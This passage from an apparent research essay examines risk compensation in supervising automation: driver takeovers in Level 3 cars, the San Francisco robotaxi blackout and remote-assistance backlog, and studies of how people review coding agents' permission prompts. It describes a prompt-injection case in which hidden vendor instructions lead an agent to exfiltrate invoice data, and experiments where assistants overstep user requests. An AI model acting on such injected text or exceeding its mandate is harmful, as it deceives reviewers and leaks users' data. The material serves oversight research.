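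Several differences could explain why so few people intervened in Virginia. They had just spent about two hours in the car on public roads, so they had seen it drive well. For half of them, the car swerved around the box, which is close to what Karakaya's drivers had wanted. They were also in a real car, where grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment could hurt them. But they knew that a second person sat behind them with a set of controls and could take over in an emergency, so they may have been trusting that person as well as the car.

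### Experts who kept watching

Professional driving assessors show how people might behave if they never fully trusted a Level 3 car. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2025) took eight assessors into Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat at mock controls in the back of a car, with a screen as their windshield, while a hired driver in front imitated an automated system limited to 60 km/h.

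One assessor briefly checked a phone, but the assessors generally kept watching the traffic and mirrors as if they were supervising a Level 2 car. They took over 43 times without a request, often because the car was too slow or had left a large gap in front that encouraged other drivers to cut in. They had sensible reasons for intervening, and in slow traffic they had time to look around first. Intervening is more dangerous at motorway speed with an obstacle nine seconds away.

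The assessors also received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They usually pressed the buttons at once and worked out the reason afterwards. One described responding to a red screen by taking over "as quickly as possible" while looking around, and another agreed that it had been a startle reaction. Some requests came at random, so the assessors searched for a cause that did not exist. Even attentive experts can therefore respond before they understand the situation, although their earlier monitoring gave them a better idea of the surrounding traffic than a driver absorbed in a film would have.

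Ordinary drivers may not stay as attentive as these assessors did. The assessors had to monitor the system, take over whenever they thought it necessary, and say aloud what they were thinking. Some of the experimenters also let situations develop until the assessors wanted to step in. Bazilinskyy and colleagues expect average drivers to be more prone to excessive trust. They propose that candidates should show they can actively supervise a car before being allowed to use one that lets them look away.

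Experts can create risks by overriding a car that is handling the situation. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (*What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, 2024) studied experts on simulated city streets because users may reject a Level 3 car's behavior and take over on their own judgment, which could make the drive less safe.

### Waiting for the car, then fighting it

Trust leads to inaction when drivers expect the car to handle a problem and nothing corrects that expectation in time. In Gothenburg, a clear request corrected it. A safe stop could make such requests less effective, because a driver may understand the request but also know that the car will stop safely without help. Only the small experiments by Ichinose and colleagues tested this possibility directly, and their results were inconclusive.

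Drivers interfere with a safe stop only if they are paying enough attention to notice what the car is doing and think another maneuver would be better. Distrust makes interference more likely, and so does stopping where no human driver would choose to stop. Reassuring drivers that the car is reliable would do little to prevent interference caused by a poor stopping place.

The same driver could ignore a takeover request and then interrupt the safe stop within a few seconds. Suppose a driver ignores the request because the car will stop anyway. Ten seconds later the car starts braking in a live lane with a lorry behind it, and the stop no longer feels safe. The driver grabs the wheel and swerves left without having used those ten seconds to check the traffic. None of these experiments tested this sequence, since Karakaya's cars announced a stop without first requesting a takeover. But his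 drivers first intervened about six seconds after the announcement began, when the car had usually started its maneuver. A driver who has relied on the stop until then is likely to know less about the surrounding traffic than one who took over at the first tone.

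## Stalled robotaxis and slow remote assistance

A driver who lets an automated car stop itself is in the car when it stops, but a robotaxi's remote assistant may be on another continent and loses almost nothing if the car waits. On the evening of 20 December 2025, robotaxis in San Francisco sent more questions than the remote staff could answer promptly, and some of the cars blocked intersections while they waited. This is the best-documented case of a safe fallback harming people who had no part in deciding to rely on it.

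### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote assistance agents to help its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents respond only when a car requests information, and that the car can use or reject their advice. They do not watch particular cars for signs of trouble. After responding, an agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

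Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. School Bus Fleet quotes one from a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on remote assistance from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the agent gave incorrect information, and the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

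Markey had written to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote assistance worked. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that the trucks' safety should not depend on anyone answering. If nobody does, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Zoox wrote that its cars can also pull over without help. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers, and that they sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed.

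Most unanswered questions are therefore harmless. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that a car that asks about a dark traffic light may stay at the intersection until an agent responds.

The earlier dispute about what counts as a safe stop applies to such a wait. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is arguably only Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules for driverless cars, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not mention whether other traffic can get past.

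Most of the burden of the wait can fall on the people behind the car. A bus full of passengers may miss a green light, or a police officer may have to move the car. Smith says that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are effectively subsidizing driverless cars. Local News Matters reports that the cost of this help is hard to calculate.

### The blackout of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo detected dark traffic signals from about noon, and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area before 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. For the first few hours they did this without notable problems, although they sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to go.

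At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its facilities had lost power. By about 5 p.m., the cars were sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, which made the congestion worse. Smith noticed from pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

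Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Lightsource reports that residents filed 20 complaints between 4:30 p.m. and just after 10 p.m. about Waymos obstructing traffic. One bus passenger waited almost 15 minutes to cross a single intersection.

City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately. Service resumed the next day.

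### Two accounts of the same evening

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, emphasizes that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many times its cars had stopped, but later disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

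SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A fire department spokesperson could not confirm the two fire incidents to reporters, according to a news report carried by Lightsource.

SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops. The 829 cars in the area would then have stopped about twice each on average. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made most of their 7,000 crossings without a long wait. Both accounts can therefore be largely right. A stalled car can still delay an ambulance, even when most crossings succeed.

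Experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff. Smith suggested that the cars might instead have been rejecting the agents' advice, or that the company might have been managing its queue badly, making delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog but does not show how well the company managed it.

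### A queue that fails when the questions arrive together

A small example shows how ten agents can be more than enough on a normal day but far too few in a blackout. The numbers are invented because Waymo has not published its request rates.

Suppose each of 800 cars sends a question once every 100 minutes on average, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. The cars send eight questions a minute, and ten agents can answer 20, so on average only four agents are busy. If the questions arrive independently of one another, a standard queueing formula gives less than a 1% chance that a car has to wait for a free agent, and only about one minute a week has more than 20 questions.

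Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car request help once every 20 minutes. The fleet starts sending 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the agents can answer, and the queue grows. The number of waiting cars reaches about 160 after ten minutes, 310 after half an hour, and 380 after an hour.

The queue stops growing only because stationary cars do not reach new intersections. It levels off when 400 cars are still moving, because they send 20 questions a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 400 cars are stuck, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

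| Agents on duty | Questions they can answer per minute | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 200 | 7 minutes |
| 25 | 50 | 20 | Half a minute |

Twenty-five agents would solve the problem, but on a normal day 21 of them would have nothing to do. Ten agents would also be enough if better software cut the cars' requests during the blackout by three quarters. Or the company could watch for a sudden increase in requests and take cars off the road within the first few minutes, before most were stuck.

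Real queues can be worse than the one in the example, where a car drives off as soon as it gets an answer. A real car may be stuck behind another stationary robotaxi, so answering the oldest question first could waste time on a car that cannot move. Smith argues that clearing such a jam may require unblocking particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

### What Waymo changed

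Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It had introduced the requests as a precaution during early deployment, and after the blackout the company said it was adapting them to its current scale. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there have more information and need fewer confirmations. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase.

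At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Its representatives would not say when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster, or how many cars it had for each remote worker.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. It did not publish the number on duty in December, so it is unclear whether staffing has increased. Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked, so there are fewer than 43 active cars per agent. But agents need certification for each kind of request, so not all 70 can answer every question.

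That is probably plenty of people for an average day. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for each hour that an agent worked. If each answer took 30 seconds, the agents could answer three or four questions per ride. Waymo says that its cars receive an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission time and the agent's work, but that average comes mostly from ordinary days, so it shows little about how long cars wait in an emergency.

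It is hard to compare other companies with Waymo because, as Markey's office found, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. A company with 20 cars per agent could be short of staff while one with 100 has agents to spare, if the first company's cars need help far more often.

### Were the agents overloaded?

Overload is a good explanation for the slow answers on 20 December. The cars had the same fallback at 2 p.m. as at 5 p.m., but delays became a notable problem only when requests surged. If agents had been taking their time because a waiting car was safe, there is no obvious reason why they would have started doing so at 5 p.m.

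Waymo's working rules also make idleness unlikely. The company bans personal devices from the operations floor and measures the accuracy and speed of agents' answers. If an agent makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification and requires retraining. That could make agents more cautious and therefore slower, especially with an unfamiliar intersection, but the cause would be fear of blame, not risk compensation.

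Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Waymo did so almost an hour after requests surged. In the queue example, most of the damage happens in the first half hour.

### Did the company buy too little attention?

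The agents were probably overloaded, but the company decides how many to employ, and an organization can show risk compensation too. If its cars wait safely when nobody answers, it may hire fewer agents or prepare less carefully for a surge than it would if an unanswered question could cause a crash.

Several facts fit this explanation. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox all argue that the safety of their vehicles does not depend on a prompt answer. A company that accepts this argument has little safety reason to pay for agents who are needed only in a blackout. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage, and expects to adjust staffing levels as better software reduces the need for help. Such forecasts can work well on ordinary days but miss a rare event that affects hundreds of cars at once.

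The company also had an incentive to economize on staff, because it did not bear the losses caused by the ambulance's delay. The driver in the earlier model ignores other people's losses in the same way.

None of this shows that Waymo would have employed more agents if waiting had been dangerous. It may have failed to foresee what a large blackout would do to its queue. That would be a serious oversight, since "California loses power all the time", as the robotics researcher Missy Cummings put it. But it would be risk compensation only if the company planned less carefully because its cars could stop safely.

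Waymo bore some of the consequences too, losing an evening's fares, angering the mayor and having to answer to regulators. A company can also have a safe fallback and still manage its response times. Zoox, for example, monitors how busy its remote staff are, and says it will call in more people, transfer work to another center or make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. It is unknown whether this would be enough in a citywide blackout.

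Evidence of organizational risk compensation would have to link staffing to the fallback. For example, internal documents might show that managers rejected a larger reserve of agents because cars stop safely when nobody answers their requests. Researchers could also check whether companies reduced the number of agents per request after their cars became better at stopping by themselves. Even then, the reduction would be excessive only if the harm to everyone affected, including the people stuck behind the cars, outweighed the savings.

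Based on the available evidence, overload convincingly explains why the answers were slow. Risk compensation could plausibly explain why the company had too few people ready to answer, but this is unproven.

### The case for stopping and asking

Operators reply that cars prevent crashes by stopping to ask for help. Waymo's cars wait for confirmation so that they don't enter an intersection when they shouldn't. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This large reduction reflects the whole driving system, so it doesn't show how much the requests for help contribute, and it doesn't account for harm from delayed ambulances.

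Cars that fail to stop can cause more serious problems. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one case, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, but a car that had stopped outside the closure and asked for help would have been much less dangerous to the workers.

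Requesting help less often can also be risky at intersections. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some of them, so a car that treated every dark signal as a four-way stop could have ignored an officer's directions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a November 2026 recall covered the cars' difficulties at manually controlled intersections. Waymo's software changes after the blackout should reduce the backlog of requests, but the cars will have to handle more situations correctly without help.

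This is a good reason to stop a car when its software has low confidence, but a weaker reason to leave it there for 20 minutes. Using more agents or suspending service earlier would have reduced the delays and kept most of the safety benefit.

Regulators may have encouraged companies to worry more about crashes than about blocked roads. California revoked the permit of Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and officials said the company had misrepresented the crash. Earlier that year, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine, the company only had to halve its fleet, under a voluntary agreement. It is reasonable to punish an injury more severely than a traffic jam, but companies will then tend to choose the cautious stop even when it inconveniences many people.

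### Later stoppages

Several more groups of robotaxis have become stuck since the San Francisco blackout, though not always because of slow remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 cars run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) attributes the incident to a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. There were some minor collisions but no injuries.

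One passenger was stuck in the middle of a ring road with large trucks passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that the system repeatedly cut off his calls for help. The car's safe stop frightened him, and a quick human response would have helped even if nobody could restart the car.

After the Baidu outage, China stopped issuing new licenses for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension gives companies a reason to prevent mass stoppages, but it also keeps Baidu's competitors from expanding, even those with better records.

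On 4 July 2026, Waymos idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote advice cannot move a car with an empty battery. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

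Events as different as a software fault, a holiday and a storm have each affected many cars at once, so companies that plan for one blocked car at a time will underestimate the resources they need, including tow trucks and charged batteries as well as remote agents. These later incidents are poor evidence of risk compensation, because there is no sign that the cars were mainly waiting for someone to answer a question.

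### Rules on response times and blocked roads

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must understand the car's situation. The 53 minutes that the dispatcher spent on hold during the blackout would now clearly violate the rules. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that officials can also order companies to clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes.

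Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but according to the California State Assembly's overview, the notice carries no specified penalty. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, but he thought a record of violations might be enough to motivate it. The DMV's power to reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area could be a stronger incentive, since a smaller fleet earns less.

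The overview does not describe any charge for the time a car blocks a road. Such a charge would shift more of the burden of waiting onto the company, much as a penalty for a missed request would shift it onto a driver.

Transit agencies have struggled to get regulators to consider blocked roads when a company expands. San Diego's agency objected to Waymo's plans partly because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout as an example. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review and approved the expansion in August. The commission's staff were reviewing Waymo's plan for passenger safety, and said the DMV was responsible for the cars' safe operation on public roads.

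The DMV now requires reports of immobilized cars, including how long each was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car counts as immobilized only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, so the reports leave out a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a remote agent answers and then drives on by itself. More than 96% of the long stops during the blackout ended with the car driving on, so most of the waiting that evening would not have appeared in these reports. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports.

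Companies must also describe their remote assistance response times to the DMV as part of their safety case. The 30-second deadline applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars. A company with too few staff could meet it during the next blackout by moving agents to the phones, which would leave even fewer people to handle those requests.

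## How well people review coding agents' permission prompts

A slow answer to a coding agent mostly delays the programmer's own work, unlike a slow answer to a robotaxi. Answering too quickly can do much more harm, because coding agents can delete files, publish private data or change a live database, and the permission prompt may be the last point at which a person can stop them.

### What a permission prompt shows

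Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a typical prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to check that a program works. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (npm test) and a list of possible answers. One of them approves the command and hands later decisions to an automated check. The other responses have these effects:

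| User's response | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Runs the command once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Runs the command, and runs similar ones in that project without asking in future |
| No, with a comment | Skips the command, gives the agent the comment and lets it carry on |
| No, without a comment | Skips the command and stops work |
| No response | Waits |

Claude Code normally denies permission requests when it runs in an automated process with nobody there to answer, according to Anthropic's guide to its permission settings. Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, don't trigger a permission prompt.

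To answer a permission prompt well, the user has to work out what the command will do, whether the task calls for it and how hard it would be to reverse. The command's text may not make these things clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the agent has put in setup.py. The paper counts uninformative prompts among the causes in 31 of 290 problem reports.

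### Waiting is safe, but approving may not be

When nobody answers a permission prompt, a coding agent only has to wait, unlike a car, which still has to bring itself to a stop. The danger is in approving a command without reading it, because the programmer may be unable to undo it.

The safe wait gives the programmer a reason to leave a prompt unanswered, but no reason to approve it unread. If risk compensation leads people to approve prompts carelessly, the protection they rely on must be something that limits the harm from a bad command, such as a backup of the files or a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

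The agent does nothing until the user answers, which may encourage careless approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who felt that the prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

It can also be sensible not to read the prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader spots half of the dangerous ones. A user would then spend more than eight hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That is well worth it if the command would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have deleted an experiment that took an hour to run.

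### What the approval rates mean

In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company described "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Gomes and McPeak describe the same loss of attention at Cursor, a competing coding tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Both companies were introducing an automated alternative to the prompts, so they had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

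A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them will approve 100%. Users refused 3%, which is 30 times the share that is dangerous in this example. They presumably refused most of these for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach, so the approval rate would barely change if everyone stopped looking for danger.

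The increase from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals more than halved, but people may have been reading less, the agents may have made fewer requests that people disliked, or the mix of users may have changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so someone who reads few prompts may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it.

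### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Measuring attention requires prompts that are known to be dangerous, so partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

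Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed every command the check allowed, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the commands.

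With so many testers, chance can hardly explain the low result. The true rate for similar people in the same conditions is probably between 12% and 16%. Anthropic's announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. The study compares the check with what people do when busy with something else. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

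### Habituation explains only part of the result

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, because the prompts look alike and almost all are harmless.

Other explanations could contribute. The testers may have been tired. They may also have learned from the requests, since 50 harmless prompts in a row are evidence that the next one will be harmless too. But by the rule of thumb that Lijo applied to AI drafts, a run that long is still consistent with a danger rate of up to about 6%. The people who had answered 50 prompts may also have been mostly those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random.

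Even at the start of the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and habituation during the session can't explain much of that. Some testers may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes" after months of using similar tools, and others may not have understood the command.

They also had little to lose, because a destructive command could not have damaged their own files or an employer's database, and they may have assumed that the study environment was disposable. In the supervisor model, stakes this low mean a very small *L*, which makes attention low from the first prompt. Low stakes could therefore explain the poor early result, while habituation could explain the later decline.

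The study can't show whether this is right, because none of the testers had more at stake. Anthropic could have told half of them that the environment was disposable and the other half that they would have to repair any damage themselves. With the same number of testers, that experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13.6% and 20%.

### Why people in other experiments refused more

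People in two independent experiments also had nothing at stake, but refused far more of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel, and 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

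| Experiment and group | People | Unsafe requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain, fullest and best organized prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The comparison is rough, because Yan's unsafe actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, which is far less serious than running a destructive command. But the results suggest that low stakes alone don't reduce refusals to 13.6%. Reviewing was the whole task in both experiments, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. Participants in the experiments also saw unsafe requests often enough to expect more. Dangerous commands are probably rarer in ordinary work than in any of these studies, so real users have less reason to expect one.

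People in Yan's experiment also distinguished between requests. Of those who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Yan let another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask" and saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. When a prompt showed an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. This is partly because people who forbade an action never saw a prompt for it. But even counting these automatic refusals, the group with rules stopped 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the other group.

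People who had set rules may have felt protected by them, which would be risk compensation, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so its members may have differed from the other participants.

### Prompts that leave out the important facts

People can also approve a dangerous request because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. In one of Hossain's examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so even a careful reader of the prompt would have no reason to refuse.

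Hossain and colleagues added information to the prompt step by step, with 20 people using each version. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. This fell to 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. When the interface linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, people approved 24.2%, although this last improvement could be due to chance.

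A large share of the unsafe approvals probably came from people who were trying to decide correctly but lacked the evidence. Neither habituation nor risk compensation explains why extra facts would help so much.

However, better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest version and 16 seconds with the short description, a difference that would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts. People also refused more harmless requests with the fullest version (14% instead of 8%). A user who finds the short prompts tiresome may stop reading the longer ones after the first few.

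### What developers say about their own reviewing

Surveys cover people working on their own projects, but they can't measure how many dangerous commands those people miss. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which could reflect habituation or justified trust.

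Some people also pay more attention when the stakes are higher. In the survey, 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77% looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Three of the interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, such as a sandbox, which is the closest example of risk compensation in prompt review.

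They may have been right to do so, since a working sandbox removes much of the danger. But a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and people may overestimate how well it isolates the agent. Another interviewee recalled an agent in a confined environment asking to delete the computer's C drive.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found similar differences in interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. One was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a demo prototype. Another, who worked on part of a larger system, approved every line of code individually.

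*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent survey, fits risk compensation less well. Of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom used coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were most careful about letting agents read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% said they often approved without close review, and least careful about internet access and external tools, at 36%. So far, this is what one would expect if people take more care when the stakes are higher.

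But developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people, said they approved six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also less careful. Of this group, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

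If attention depended mainly on the stakes, both groups should have been more careful than average. They may have had other safeguards, received more prompts than they could read, or judged their own reviewing more harshly because they thought more about security. The survey can't separate these explanations because all the answers describe what people believe they do.

Of the developers who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Checking the finished code may make people feel safe, but it can't show them that the agent sent a password to a website while writing it.

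Overload is another plausible cause. In the same survey, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, even though most said agents had reduced their overall workload.

### How reviewers change over months

Most of these studies cover a single session or questionnaire. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. It comes after the agent has done the work, so the reviewer judges a finished product instead of a single command.

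Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also left fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews and 0.79 in their latest. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. That argument is not very strong, because reviewers who read every line would still find less to criticize and write fewer comments if the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

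Overload may also have contributed. The median time from submitting a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers had a growing backlog. A backlog gives people a reason to skim, whatever they think of the agents.

### Why plans may get a closer look

Before it starts a task, Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny may still pay close attention to other decisions.

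Part of the gap exists because rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a command. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes, so someone who likes a plan but wants one more feature counts as having rejected it. If every version had a 39% chance of rejection, a plan would need about 1.6 versions on average before the user approved it, which suggests little conflict. Refusing a command without a comment, however, stops the agent's work.

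Plans also cover what developers care about most. When Wu and colleagues asked people why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can easily spot a misunderstanding in a plan written in ordinary language, while a single command may look reasonable even if the whole approach is wrong.

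Checking a plan also saves the user work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent time on plans so they would have less code to review and repair later. In the supervisor model, a bad plan has a larger *L* than a typical bad command, because the user can expect to lose an afternoon to it. Plans are also far less frequent than commands, and they arrive before the work begins, when the user is already thinking about the task. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful people.

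The rejection rate doesn't show how well people spot dangerous plans, because nobody has tested this by inserting one into a session, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Reviewing a plan carefully may also make people less careful afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, although agents don't always follow their plans.

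## Idle pauses and automatic approval in coding agents

When a coding agent gets no answer to a permission prompt, it waits. This idle pause is its safe stop, and its main drawback is lost time. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a long task and leaves for an hour's lunch. Five minutes later, the agent asks whether it may install a package, and the remaining 55 minutes are wasted. But unlike a driver, the programmer can turn off the requests.

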